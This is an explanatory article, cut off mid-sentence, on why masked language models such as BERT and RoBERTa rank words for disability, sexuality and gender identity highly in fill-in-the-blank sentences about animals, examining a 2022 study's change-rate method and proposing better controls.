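# Why masked language models link animal names and other neutral nouns with words for disability, sexuality and gender identity

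## What does it mean for a masked language model to link a noun with an identity word?

A masked language model is a program that predicts hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. Given "She is a horse who is ___", it returns a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. *Speciesist Language and Nonhuman Animal Bias in English Masked Language Models* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2022) tested four models on sentences like this, using 46 animal names, including "human". The paper is mainly about prejudice against animals, but some of its results concern people. For sentences that referred to a horse as a person, with "she" or "he" and "who", the five words RoBERTa ranked highest were "Transgender", "lesbian", "deaf", "transgender" and "transsexual".

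Few people would finish the sentence that way, and RoBERTa may not either, because "favoured" has a narrow meaning here. Takeshita and colleagues ranked words by how much their probability rose when the sentence changed from describing a thing ("It is a horse which is ___") to describing a person. A word can top that ranking and still be a very unlikely ending.

### The four models and what people use them for

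All four models date from 2018 and 2019. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, introduced the first at Google; its larger version has 24 layers of computation and about 340 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's architecture and trained it for longer on ten times as much text. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, trained a network 40% smaller to reproduce BERT's output probabilities, and it kept 97% of BERT's score on a standard set of language tests. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, made all the layers share one set of parameters, which cut the large version to 18 million. (Since DistilBERT learned from BERT's outputs, agreement between those two is weaker evidence of a general pattern than agreement between BERT and RoBERTa.)

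Engineers call models in this family encoders because they usually turn a text into a list of numbers that represents it. Chatbots run on decoders, which write text from left to right. Encoders are still widely used. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) recommends them for tasks whose output is a label, a part of the input text or a search score. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) lists current uses, including finding documents for a chatbot to draw on, filtering training text for larger models, and scoring answers during reinforcement learning. Newer encoders include ModernBERT, EuroBERT and mmBERT, which *NeoMME* (2026) describes as updates of the BERT family with longer inputs and more languages.

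The old models are still widely downloaded. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) reports that the smaller BERT was downloaded 90 million times in March 2025 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) reports that text encoders account for more than 45% of downloads from the site's 50 largest publishers, and decoders for 9.5%. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, since one automated system can fetch the same file many times, but the gap between encoders and decoders is large.

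Hardly any of these applications fill in blanks. Developers usually replace the trained network's output layer with one suited to their task, then train the model a little further. Fill-in tests therefore measure the output of a layer that most products discard.

### How a model fills a blank

Before training, the developers fix a vocabulary of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The procedure of Devlin and colleagues picks 15% of the tokens in each passage at random. It replaces 80% of these with a marker that stands for a blank, swaps 10% for random tokens and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model must predict the original token in each of the picked positions. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the original token, so a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.7. After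 each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the penalty.

This procedure gives the lowest penalty to the model whose probabilities best match the words writers used in similar places, whatever their reasons for using them. It does not specify what a horse is or which sentences are true.

Once training is over, filling a blank takes four steps. The program first turns each token of the sentence into a vector, which in the larger BERT is a list of 1,024 numbers. Each layer then recalculates every vector using the others, so that the vector at the blank comes to depend on "she", "horse" and "who" together. A small final layer converts that vector into the context vector $h$. Lastly, the program gives every token $w$ in the vocabulary a score:

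$$s_w = e_w \cdot h + b_w$$

Here $e_w$ is a vector that the model stores for the token, and $b_w$ is a single stored number that is the same in every sentence. The dot means multiplying $e_w$ and $h$ entry by entry and adding up the products, so the score is high when the two vectors point in similar directions.

Scores can be negative and have no fixed scale. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

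$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(s_w)}{\sum_v \exp(s_v)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so if one token's probability rises, the combined probability of the others must fall by the same amount.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the vocabulary has four words, vectors have two entries, and "She is a horse who is ___" yields $h = (2, -1)$. If "deaf" has the vector $(1, -1)$ and $b = -1$, its score is $2 \times 1 + (-1) \times (-1) - 1 = 2$. In the same way, "beautiful", with $(1.5, 0)$ and $b = 1$, scores 4; "here", with $(-1, -1)$ and $b = 2$, scores 1; and "ripe", with $(0, 1)$ and $b = 0$, scores −1. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6 for "beautiful", 7.4 for "deaf", 2.7 for "here" and 0.4 for "ripe", which add up to 65.1. Dividing by that total gives "beautiful" a probability of 0.84 and "deaf" 0.11.

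In a real model, part of a word's score reflects only how common the word is. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) tested whether BERT makes this adjustment through $b_w$ or through a constant vector that the final layer adds to $h$. They removed each in turn and measured the distance between the smaller BERT's average predictions and real word frequencies, where zero is a perfect match. The distance rose from 0.20 to 0.39 without the constant vector, but only to 0.23 without $b_w$. Both terms raise the scores of common words and lower those of rare words, regardless of the sentence.

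### Why the probabilities are so small

Real vocabularies are far larger than four words. The version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters has roughly 29,000 tokens, and RoBERTa has about 50,000. If each model spread its probability evenly, a token would get about 0.00003 in BERT and 0.00002 in RoBERTa. Even a probability as small as 0.001 is therefore about fifty times the even share in RoBERTa.

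For "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful ___", Sanh and colleagues report that BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life", followed by a long tail of sensible endings such as "future", "story" and "world". A blank after "who is" has an even longer tail, since almost any adjective fits. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Unmasking the Mask*, use "The chess player was ___" to show that when many words fit, each gets only a small share of the probability. They also measured how often models recovered the one word designated as correct in StereoSet, a collection of crowd-written sentences for testing stereotypes. BERT recovered it 2.2% of the time and RoBERTa 3.2%. A test built on such blanks therefore often compares very small numbers, though low figures like these are not a sign that the model is broken.

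The vocabulary also limits which words can appear, because each blank takes only one token. "Deaf" is one token in these models. "Hard of hearing" and "wheelchair user" are several tokens each, so neither can appear in a list of fillers, however often writers use them. Kaneko and Bollegala list the restriction to single words as a drawback of artificial test sentences. An identity term's absence from a list is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't link it with the noun.

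Tokenization affects the published results in other ways. RoBERTa has separate tokens for "Transgender" and "transgender", so its five entries for "horse" include only four different words. One of BERT's top five for "frog" in sentences about things is "##olate", where "##" marks a token that continues a word.

### Three claims that sound alike

"The model associates 'dog' with 'deaf'" could mean three things, any of which can be true while the other two are false. It could mean that "deaf" is a likely way to fill the blank in "She is a dog who is ___". It could mean that "deaf" is more likely after "dog" than after "teacher" or "chair" in the same sentence. Or it could mean that "deaf" is more likely in one sentence frame than in another with the same noun, such as after "She is a dog who is" than after "It is a dog which is".

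We can show this with the invented model above. Suppose replacing "horse" with "teacher" changes the context vector to $(2, -1.1)$, and the sentence about a thing gives $(1, 1)$. The results for the same four words are then as follows.

| Word | "She is a horse who is ___" | "She is a teacher who is ___" | "It is a horse which is ___" |
|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | 0.839 | 0.826 | 0.749 |
| deaf | 0.114 | 0.124 | 0.023 |
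| here | 0.042 | 0.045 | 0.061 |
| ripe | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.167 |

"Beautiful" is by far the most likely filler in every column. "Deaf" is slightly less likely for the horse than for the teacher, so this model has no special link between horses and deafness. But "deaf" is five times as likely in the first column as in the last, while "beautiful" is only 12% more likely. "Deaf" therefore comes first when the words are ranked by that ratio.

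Takeshita and colleagues used a ranking of this last kind. They averaged each word's probability over two human sentences, which refer to the animal as a person, and over six object sentences, which refer to it as a thing with "it", "this" or "that". They called the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages the change rate. Their list for "dog" in RoBERTa includes "deaf", but this shows only a difference in the word's average probability between the two kinds of sentence.

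The ratio behaves quite differently from the probability itself. For one word $w$ and two sentences A and B, the formulas above give

$$\frac{p_A(w)}{p_B(w)} = \exp\big(e_w \cdot (h_A - h_B)\big) \times \frac{Z_B}{Z_A}$$

where $Z$ is the sum at the bottom of the softmax. The term $b_w$ has dropped out, and so has the constant vector inside $h$, because both are the same in A and B. (Averaging over several sentences does not bring them back.) These are the terms in which Kobayashi and colleagues found BERT's adjustment for word frequency. A list of likely fillers leans towards common words, then, and a list ranked by change rate loses much of that lean. A word that climbs from 0.00001 to 0.0001 will outrank one that climbs from 0.1 to 0.5.

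Takeshita and colleagues dropped words whose probability was below the even share in both kinds of sentence, as well as words whose ratio was unremarkable. For RoBERTa the even share is about 0.00002, so a word with a probability of 0.00003 could enter the list for "horse". Their lists omit the probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether "transgender" had a substantial probability of filling the blank or a tiny one that was even smaller in the object sentences.

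A ratio between two sentences about a horse also doesn't isolate the effect of the word "horse". Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot detect words that go with an animal's name, since such words may be just as likely in both frames. Testing for a link to the noun requires either comparing it with a second noun in the same frame, as in the teacher column, or running the model again with the noun hidden as well. Kaneko and Bollegala trace the second method to Kurita and colleagues (2019), who called the resulting figure the prior probability. If "deaf" is about as likely with the noun hidden as it is with "horse" in place, its probability comes from the rest of the sentence, including "she" and "who".

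## What did the tests with animal names find?

Takeshita and colleagues were studying speciesism, the unjustified worse treatment of beings that do not belong to a certain species. They wanted to know whether a model's predictions about an animal change with the grammar of the sentence. English speakers often call an animal "it" and write "the pig which" where they would write "the woman who". Takeshita and colleagues expected the models to predict more negative words with "it" and "which" than with "she" and "who". The words for disability, sexuality and gender identity appeared with "she" and "who". The researchers were not looking for these words, and the paper hardly discusses them. It mentions "bisexual" once, as an example of the "personality and gender-related attributes" that the models linked with animals described as people.

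### How the test worked

Takeshita and colleagues started from an online A-to-Z list of animals and kept the one-word names that occur more than 20,000 times in English Wikipedia. That left 46 names, from "horse" (194,363 occurrences) to "molly" (21,353), a small aquarium fish. The counts include all of a word's meanings, and "turkey" comes second with 187,079, presumably because of the country. The researchers knew that "turkey" and "crane" have other senses, but kept such names because they could not tell in advance which meanings the models had learned.

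Each name went into eight sentences: two human sentences, one with "she" and one with "he", and six object sentences, which combine "this", "that" or "it" at the start with "which" or "that" in the middle. With $\bar p$ for a word's average probability in each set, the change rate of a word $w$ is

$$\text{change rate}(w) = \log \frac{\bar p_{\text{object}}(w)}{\bar p_{\text{human}}(w)}$$

A word with an average probability of 0.00002 in the object sentences and 0.0002 in the human ones has a change rate of log 0.1, or about −2.3. A large positive value means the word is much more probable in the object sentences, and a large negative value means it is much more probable in the human ones. Because the probabilities are averaged, a word can have a high average even if it is probable only after "she". For example, if "lesbian" has a probability of 0.0004 after "She is a horse who is" and almost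 zero after "He is a horse who is", its average is about 0.0002.

Besides the words below the even share, the authors removed every word whose change rate was less than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean for all words. They chose this threshold by experiment. If change rates followed a bell curve, this filter alone would keep about 5% of the words, or about 1,450 of BERT's 29,000 tokens.

From the remaining words, the paper lists the five with the strongest change in each direction for every name and every model, which makes 368 lists. The lists omit any word ranked sixth or lower, so a small difference in probability can determine whether "deaf" appears for an animal.

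The object sentences produced much of what Takeshita and colleagues were looking for. BERT's lists for "chicken", "pig" and "turkey" all include "slaughtered", and RoBERTa's lists for "chicken" and "pig" include "dried" and "harvested". The researchers put words they considered possibly harmful in bold, and a caption gives four examples, which are an obscenity, "slaughtered", "ripe" and "beef". All four come from object sentences, and by harm the researchers mean harm to animals. They count "ripe" because it presents an animal as food.

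The results gave less support to their expectation about negative words. They ran the remaining words through VADER, a program that rates words as positive, negative or neutral, and the human sentences had the larger share of negative words in every model except BERT. But VADER rates "slaughtered" as neutral, so it probably undercounts negative words in the object sentences.

### How often the identity terms appear

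The table below shows, for each model, how many of the 45 names other than "human" have a given word in their list for human sentences. The counts ignore capitalization and treat "autism" and "autistic" as the same word.

| Word | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deaf | 3 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| blind | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| autistic, autism | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| lesbian | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
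| bisexual | 8 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| homosexual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| transgender | 0 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| transsexual | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| At least one of these | 13 | 15 | 16 | 5 |

None of these words appears in any list for object sentences, so the basic finding holds in three of the models. For roughly a third of the animal names in those models, at least one of the five words that gain most from "she", "he" and "who" is an identity term. In ALBERT, this is true of one name in nine.

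The table leaves out "mute", which is hard to classify. It is an old word for a person who does not speak, and many deaf people find it offensive. But it may simply describe the animal, since animals don't speak either, and one species of swan, a name on the list, is called the mute swan. BERT lists "mute" for 31 of the 45 names, and counting it would raise BERT's total from 13 to 33 without changing the other models' totals. A few rarer words are also doubtful. For example, counting "eunuch", which ALBERT lists for "bombay" and "crane", would add one name to that model's total.

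The terms linked with animal names vary a good deal between models. "Deaf" is in twelve of DistilBERT's lists and none of ALBERT's, although the developers trained both on Wikipedia and the same collection of unpublished books. "Transsexual" appears only in RoBERTa's lists. The claim that "masked language models associate animals with deafness" is therefore true of three models at most, and for BERT the evidence comes from "molly", "persian" and "turkey".

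Surprisingly, "gay" and "disabled" appear in none of the lists, even though "gay" is far more common in English than "transsexual". This may be partly because ranking by ratio gives common words no advantage. The opposites of the identity terms are mostly missing too. "Straight" and "hearing" never appear, and "sighted" appears only once, for "moth" in DistilBERT, next to "blind" and "blinded".

### What else is in the lists

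Identity terms make up 78 of the 900 entries for the 45 animals, or about 9%. Most of the rest are words for a character's personality, job, age or role in a story.

In BERT, "sarcastic" appears for 36 of the 45 animals, "psychic" for 25, "blonde" for 18 and "Ninja" for 10. RoBERTa's most frequent words are "superhuman" (11) and "heroic" (10), followed by "deaf" and "romantic" (9 each). In DistilBERT, "psychic" appears for 27 animals and "narrator" for 18, and words for witches and princesses are also common. In ALBERT, "dreamer" appears for 29. Other words include names from fiction, such as Cinderella, Ariel and Loki, and ages from thirteen to nineteen. BERT's five words for "beetle" are "coach", "coaching", "coaches", "Swiss" and "midfielder", which seem related to football and have no obvious connection with insects.

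A simple reading is that "she", "he" and "who" lead the models to predict words that apply to people and hardly ever to things, such as "deaf", "lesbian", "sarcastic", "widowed" and "bartender". The lists don't show that the models single out disability or sexuality from other ways of describing a person. But this reading doesn't explain why these particular words rank so near the top, when English has thousands of adjectives for people.

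### Which animals draw them

All five words that RoBERTa gives for "horse" are identity terms. The other models give none. BERT gives "unnamed", "pink", "sarcastic", "blonde" and "Ariel", DistilBERT gives "heroine", "grandmother", "witches", "fairies" and "princess", and ALBERT gives "caring", "fearless", "helpless", "trusting" and "perfection". The RoBERTa result for "horse" illustrates the pattern well but is a poor guide to how general it is.

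Only four names have an identity term in three or more models.

| Name | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turkey | deaf | deaf | deaf, transgender | transgender |
| newfoundland | bisexual | deaf, transsexual, bisexual | bisexual, transgender | transgender |
| molly | deaf | deaf | bisexual, deaf, transgender | none |
| crane | none | deaf | deaf | homosexual |

Four names had an identity term in at least three models, which is not many more than chance would give. If the identity terms had been spread at random over the 45 names, with 13 names getting one in BERT, 15 in RoBERTa, 16 in DistilBERT and 5 in ALBERT, then on average 2.6 names would have had a term in at least three models and 12.2 would have had none in any. The actual number with none was 13. BERT and RoBERTa both had identity terms for five of the same names (dog, molly, newfoundland, tiger and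 turkey), where chance would give 4.3.

The models mostly disagree about which animals go with identity terms. "Turkey" and "newfoundland" are possible exceptions, since they appear in all four columns and chance would put only 0.17 names there on average. But unusual patterns are easy to find in a table after looking at it. The same caution applies to "deaf", which three models list for both "molly" and "turkey".

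Each of these four words also has a well-known meaning that isn't an animal. Newfoundland is a Canadian island, Molly is a woman's name, and RoBERTa's object list for "crane" ("erected", "automated", "propelled", "loader", "towed") clearly describes the machine. Two of the same researchers, Takeshita and Rzepka, later reused the list of names to search the titles of research papers for *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024). They excluded "bombay", "newfoundland", "persian", "robin" and "tang" as unlikely to refer to animals. "Molly" and "pike" are also missing from their new list.

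Those seven names get identity terms about twice as often as the others. Across the four models, 13 of the 28 lists for the seven names (46%) contain an identity term, compared with 36 of the 152 lists for the other 38 animals (24%). Much of the gap comes from DistilBERT, where six of the seven names have a term. In the other three models together, the figures are 33% and 23%, a difference too small to rely on with only 21 lists for the seven names. If a model treats "molly" or "persian" as a word for a person, then "She is a persian who is deaf" is an ordinary sentence, and the result has little to do with animals. But this can't be the whole explanation, because "dog", "cat" and "horse" get several identity terms each in RoBERTa, and the object lists for "turkey" are about poultry and meat in both BERT and RoBERTa.

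### Does "human" clear the template of blame?

Takeshita and colleagues argue that the pattern must come from the combination of the sentence and the animal name, not from "a bias in the template sentence itself". They reason that if the sentence, with its "she" and "who", brought up these words whatever noun it contained, they would also appear in the lists for "human". Those lists lack many of the personality and gender-related words found in the animals' lists.

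The lists support this poorly. BERT's five words for "human" are "bisexual", "Ninja", "sarcastic", "blonde" and "lesbian". All five also appear for animals, and the authors chose "bisexual" to illustrate the pattern. Excluding "mute", "human" ties with "wolf" for the most identity terms in BERT, with two each.

The other three models give no identity terms for "human". RoBERTa gives "bartender" and the ages sixteen to nineteen, DistilBERT gives "princess", "witch", "emerald", "angel" and "witches", and ALBERT gives "savior", "loves", "protector", "loving" and "beloved". In this respect "human" is much like a typical animal name, because most animal names have no identity terms in these models either. In RoBERTa, 30 of the 45 animal names have none.

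The authors' cluster diagrams also suggest that the words for "human" resemble those for some animals. To compare two names, they divided the number of surviving words the names share by the size of the smaller set, and a program then grouped the names with the most overlap. Farm animals were mostly grouped together for both BERT and RoBERTa, as the authors had hoped. If the words for "human" were unlike those for every animal, "human" would join the tree last and appear at one end of the row. Instead, it appears between "snake" and "wolf" in BERT's diagram and between "tang" and "eagle" in RoBERTa's.

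One point in the authors' favour is that BERT's list for "human" lacks "mute", while its lists for most animals include it. This would make sense if the word has to do with animals' lack of speech, but the lists for 14 animals lack it too. Comparing animals with a single noun can't settle the matter, and "human" is an especially poor choice because hardly anyone writes "She is a human who is" or "It is a human which is". A better test would use the same eight sentences with ordinary nouns for people and things, such as "teacher" and "chair".

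### The separate experiment on "who" and "which"

For the paper's other experiment, Takeshita and colleagues searched Books3, a collection of about 100 gigabytes of published books, for sentences in which "who", "whose", "whom", "which" or "that" refers to one of the 46 names. They masked the pronoun and checked whether the model preferred a pronoun for people or one for things. For each name, they took the share of "who" sentences in which the model wrongly preferred "which" or "that", and subtracted the share of "which" and "that" sentences in which it wrongly preferred "who", "whose" or "whom". The result ranges from −1, for a model that always treats the animal as a person, to 1, for a model that always treats it as a thing.

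They then compared these scores with how often writers use "that" and "which" for each animal in Wikipedia and in the collection of unpublished books. The correlation was 0.77 for BERT, 0.55 for RoBERTa, 0.81 for DistilBERT and 0.74 for ALBERT. Squaring these figures shows that the frequencies account for 30% to 66% of the variation in the scores. The authors attribute RoBERTa's lower figure to its additional training text, which they did not count.

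These correlations are good evidence that the models' choice of pronoun follows the text they learned from. The finding doesn't extend to identity terms, because the blank always held a pronoun and nobody counted how often "deaf" or "transgender" occurs near an animal's name. The correlations therefore don't explain RoBERTa's list for "horse", which came from a different experiment.

The pronoun scores help a little with the question of double meanings. After "human", the five names that RoBERTa most readily treated as people were "persian", "molly", "newfoundland", "bombay" and "robin". Takeshita and Rzepka later left all five out of their list. The 2022 paper attributes the results for "persian" and "newfoundland" to their being breed names, which suggest an individual animal more than "cat" or "dog" does. It seems at least as likely that many of these sentences were about Persian people,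 or about people called Molly and Robin.

### Has anyone repeated the test?

The closest thing to a replication is an earlier version of the study, a short paper in Japanese by Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2021), *英語の言語モデルに内在する種差別的バイアスの分析* ("Analysis of speciesist bias inherent in the English language model"). It used the same eight sentences with "cow", "cattle", "pig", "chicken", "sheep" and "turkey". For the human sentences, it gives one list of fifteen words per model, with their probabilities. RoBERTa's list includes "Lesbian", "lesbian" and "Transgender", along with words such as "Married", "divorced", "musician" and "lawyer".

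The 2022 lists look different. For the five of the six names that appear in both papers, RoBERTa's later lists contain only one identity term, "deaf" for "turkey". Since the model and the sentences are the same, the difference must come from "cattle", from how the results were combined and filtered, or from a detail of the setup that neither paper describes. In any of these cases, the top of the ranking depends on choices unrelated to what the model learned about animals.

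The 2021 paper used a version of BERT that ignores capital letters. The fifteen words from that version include "deaf", "clumsy", "sarcastic" and "blonde", so part of the pattern appears in both versions. They don't include "mute", which the version in the 2022 test listed for all five shared names. The 2022 version listed "deaf" only for "turkey".

Later work on speciesism moved to chatbots and to different tests. Takeshita and Rzepka asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether 163 acts, such as eating chicken liver, are morally wrong. Their summary of the 2022 results mentions "slaughtered" and the obscenities but none of the identity terms. Takeshita built a set of questions in Japanese for *Towards Evaluation for Speciesist Bias in AI with Question Answering Datasets*. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) measured large language models' attitudes to animals with a new benchmark, psychological scales and text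 completion. Nobody appears to have published results for the original eight sentences on ModernBERT or any other recent encoder, though the test would cost little, since the models are free to download and the 2022 team announced that it would put its code on GitHub.

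## How much of the pattern comes from the way it was measured?

The way the pattern was measured probably accounts for a large part of it, though nobody has published the comparison that would give an exact share. The change rate is good at finding words that suit a person but not a thing, though it is poor at finding words that suit a horse better than a teacher.

### What the change rate measures

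Take one human sentence and one object sentence with the same noun, such as "She is a dog who is ___" and "It is a dog which is ___". The formula for the ratio of two probabilities, with logarithms taken on both sides, becomes

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{human}}(w)}{p_{\text{object}}(w)} = e_w \cdot (h_{\text{human}} - h_{\text{object}}) - c$$

where $c = \log Z_{\text{human}} - \log Z_{\text{object}}$. (The published change rate has the two probabilities the other way up, which only reverses the sign.) Since $c$ is the same for every word, it can't affect the order of the list. The order depends only on how far each word's stored vector $e_w$ extends in the direction in which the context vector moves when the grammar changes.

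The terms that adjust for word frequency cancel again, and the difference between the two context vectors probably contains little information about frequency. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors in the smaller BERT, just before the final layer adds its constant vector, were almost at right angles to that constant vector. The average cosine was 0.08 (ignoring the sign), where 0 is a right angle and 1 means the same line.

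Common words also have less room to rise. Because no probability exceeds 1, a word with a probability of 0.05 in the object sentences can rise at most twentyfold, while one that starts at 0.0000002 can rise five-million-fold. An all-purpose adjective such as "beautiful" is therefore unlikely to top the list, however often the model would use it.

Suppose the context vector were the sum of a part from the frame and a part from the noun. The noun's part would then cancel too, and every animal would get the same ranking, though the words that clear the probability threshold could still differ. Real models combine words in more complicated ways, so the lists differ. But they overlap a good deal, as we would expect from the simple sum. In Takeshita and colleagues' lists, a few words, such as "sarcastic", appear for most of the animals.

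The eight sentences also change two pronouns together, the one at the start and the one after the noun, so they can't show whether "lesbian" rises because of "she" or because of "who". Adding sentences that change only one pronoun would show this. "She is a dog that is ___" is good English, and "It is a dog who is ___" is at least possible.

### The probabilities behind the 2021 lists

The 2021 Japanese paper gives the kind of figures that the 2022 lists omit: both average probabilities for each of the fifteen words that gained most in the human sentences. (It defines the change from probability A to probability B as (B − A)/A, which puts the words in the same order as the ratio does.) The table below gives nine of the thirty entries. The last column divides the probability in the human sentences by the even share. (This version of BERT has about 30,500 tokens.)

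| Word | Model | Object sentences | Human sentences | Ratio | Multiple of the even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | RoBERTa | 0.00000066 | 0.00010675 | 162 | 5.4 |
| Lesbian | RoBERTa | 0.00000019 | 0.00002547 | 134 | 1.3 |
| divorced | RoBERTa | 0.00002481 | 0.00259995 | 105 | 130 |
| Transgender | RoBERTa | 0.00000057 | 0.00005398 | 95 | 2.7 |
| lesbian | RoBERTa | 0.00000436 | 0.00036320 | 83 | 18 |
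| married | RoBERTa | 0.00015990 | 0.00937410 | 59 | 470 |
| who | BERT | 0.00005076 | 0.10738710 | 2,116 | 3,300 |
| clumsy | BERT | 0.00015624 | 0.00772255 | 49 | 240 |
| deaf | BERT | 0.00025530 | 0.00945593 | 37 | 290 |

"Lesbian" barely qualifies for the list, because its probability in the human sentences is about 1 in 39,000 and the threshold is about 1 in 50,000. Doubling the threshold would remove it and five others of RoBERTa's fifteen words. It ranks third because its probability in the object sentences, the denominator of the ratio, is only about a hundredth of the even share. Ratios with such small denominators are unreliable, and models may also be less accurate about rare words. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest this for the smaller versions of GPT-2, a model that writes text from left to right.

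The capitalized words show the effect of ranking by ratio most clearly. "Married" comes first in RoBERTa's list and "married" thirteenth, although "married" is 88 times as probable in the human sentences. "Lesbian" also outranks "lesbian", which is 14 times as probable. Ranked by probability, the same fifteen words would begin with "married", "divorced", "lesbian", "atheist" and "seventeen".

The fifteen words the paper lists together account for only 1.3% of RoBERTa's probability in the human sentences. The three identity tokens ("Lesbian", "lesbian" and "Transgender") have 0.04%, while the four marital-status tokens have 1.2%, 27 times as much. On these figures, RoBERTa is much more likely to describe a farm animal as married than as lesbian.

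BERT, however, gives "deaf" a probability of almost 1%, more than any other adjective in its list, and the word would pass even a much stricter threshold. That is a substantial probability for a blank with so many possible endings. But the paper gives no figure for "She is a teacher who is deaf", so the result doesn't show that the animal names affect the probability.

BERT's list also suggests that the model makes poor predictions for the sentence. The top word is "who", with a probability of 11%, which would give "She is a cow who is who". Six of the fifteen words are pronouns or question words, with a combined probability of 14%, compared with 2% for the other nine.

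The paper gives one value per word for all six farm animals together, presumably an average, so these figures don't show the results for horses or dogs specifically. An average of 0.000025 for "Lesbian" could come from about the same probability for every noun, or from 0.00015 for "turkey" and almost nothing for the other five.

### Why "who is" brings up words for people

If "she", "he" and "who" simply make the model more likely to predict words that describe people, that would also explain why the ratios are so large. Adjectives that apply only to people have almost no probability in the object sentences, so even a modest probability in the human sentences produces a very large ratio. "Old" and "black" suit a cow, a chair and a woman about equally well, so their ratios should stay fairly close to 1.

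Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, showed that language models readily make this kind of switch. They used 60 short stories, written for a study of human brain responses, in which an object behaves like a person. In one, a girl sits next to a diamond who eats erasers and sings songs, and the story ends by calling the diamond either "foolish" or "valuable". With the story, every model gave words like "foolish" a higher probability on average than words like "valuable", and the large models did so in over 90% of the stories. Without the story, the models gave "valuable" the higher probability. A single short sentence of context also shifted the models towards words for living beings.

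Hanna and colleagues tested GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA, which all read from left to right, so their result applies to BERT and RoBERTa only by analogy. The analogy seems fair, because masked models also learn from which words appear together. If a few words of context can lead a model to predict "foolish" as a description of a diamond, "she" and "who" should also be able to lead a masked model to predict "divorced" for a cow.

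RoBERTa's fifteen words from 2021 fit this account, since hardly any of them could describe a thing. Five are occupations, four concern marital status, three are identity tokens, and the others are "atheist", "seventeen" and "Nobody". The account may also explain why some words are missing from the 2022 lists. A setting can be disabled and a road can be straight, so "disabled" and "straight" should lose less than "lesbian" when the sentence is about a thing.

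"Deaf" fits this explanation less well, because animals can be deaf. In BERT's object sentences, "deaf" already had about eight times the even share, whereas "lesbian" had about a fifth of the even share in RoBERTa's. So the high ratio for "deaf" can't come simply from the word being impossible for an animal. Something about "she", "he" and "who" makes an already plausible description much more plausible.

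If the account is right, "She is a peanut who is ___" should bring up much the same words as "She is a horse who is ___", which would be easy to check. If "deaf", "lesbian" and "transgender" gain as much probability with "peanut" and "chair" as with "horse", the animal names explain very little of the pattern.

### Comparing the noun with a hidden noun

One way to isolate the noun's effect is to divide a word's probability by its prior probability, which is its probability when the noun is masked too. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) introduced this method in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* to test whether BERT links "programmer" with men. The probability of "he" in "___ is a programmer" isn't enough to show this, because BERT might favour "he" at the start of any such sentence. Word frequency causes a similar problem in other tests of bias. Kaneko and Bollegala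 found that words for advantaged groups are significantly more common than words for disadvantaged groups, which distorts measures that rely on raw probabilities.

Kurita and colleagues run the model twice. They first hide "he" and record its probability with "programmer" in place. Then they hide "programmer" as well and record the probability of "he", which gives the prior. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. To measure gender bias, they calculate the same score for "she" and subtract it from the score for "he".

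Applied to the animal sentences, the score for a word $w$ and a noun is

$$\text{score}(w, \text{noun}) = \log\frac{p(w \mid \text{frame with the noun})}{p(w \mid \text{frame with the noun hidden})}$$

In an invented example, "deaf" might have a probability of 0.008 in "She is a horse who is ___" and 0.010 when "horse" is hidden too. The score is log 0.8, or about −0.22. As Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020) explain in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, the score is negative when adding a word makes the other word less likely, and positive when it makes the other word more likely. Here "horse" would slightly reduce the probability of "deaf", even if "deaf" came top of the change-rate list. Both runs use the same frame, so the separate effects of "she" and "who" largely cancel out, and the score mainly reflects the effect of the noun.

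*What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022) applies the score to everyday nouns that have nothing to do with social groups, and calculates it in both directions. The same check would be useful here. One could hide "horse" and see whether "deaf" makes it more likely. If a model's probabilities were fully consistent, both directions would give the same score, because by Bayes' rule $p(w \mid n)/p(w) = p(n \mid w)/p(n)$. Training a masked model doesn't guarantee this consistency, so a large disagreement would cast doubt on the measurement.

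Kurita and colleagues tried the score on five word sets from studies of human associations. BERT showed significant associations in all five, while an older method that compares word vectors found none. The set that tests whether flowers go with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones had an effect size of 0.87, close to the 0.89 for a set about white and black people. A high score therefore shows that a model links two words, but it can't show on its own whether the link is harmful.

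A score corrected for the prior is still a ratio, so $b_w$ cancels again, and a rare word can still get a high score from a tiny probability. The raw probabilities therefore need to appear next to the scores. Kurita and colleagues also found that many of the original words made their templates ungrammatical, which led to low probabilities, so they substituted common words such as "he" and "flower" to avoid large swings in the results.

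Hiding the noun doesn't give a neutral baseline either. In "She is a ___ who is ___", a model probably fills the first blank with "woman" or "girl", so the prior largely reflects nouns for people. Researchers can avoid this by comparing "horse" with nouns they choose themselves.

### Comparing nouns and frames together

The smallest useful design has two nouns and two frames, which gives four sentences. "Teacher" could serve as the control noun. One then calculates the change from the object frame to the human frame for each noun and divides one by the other:

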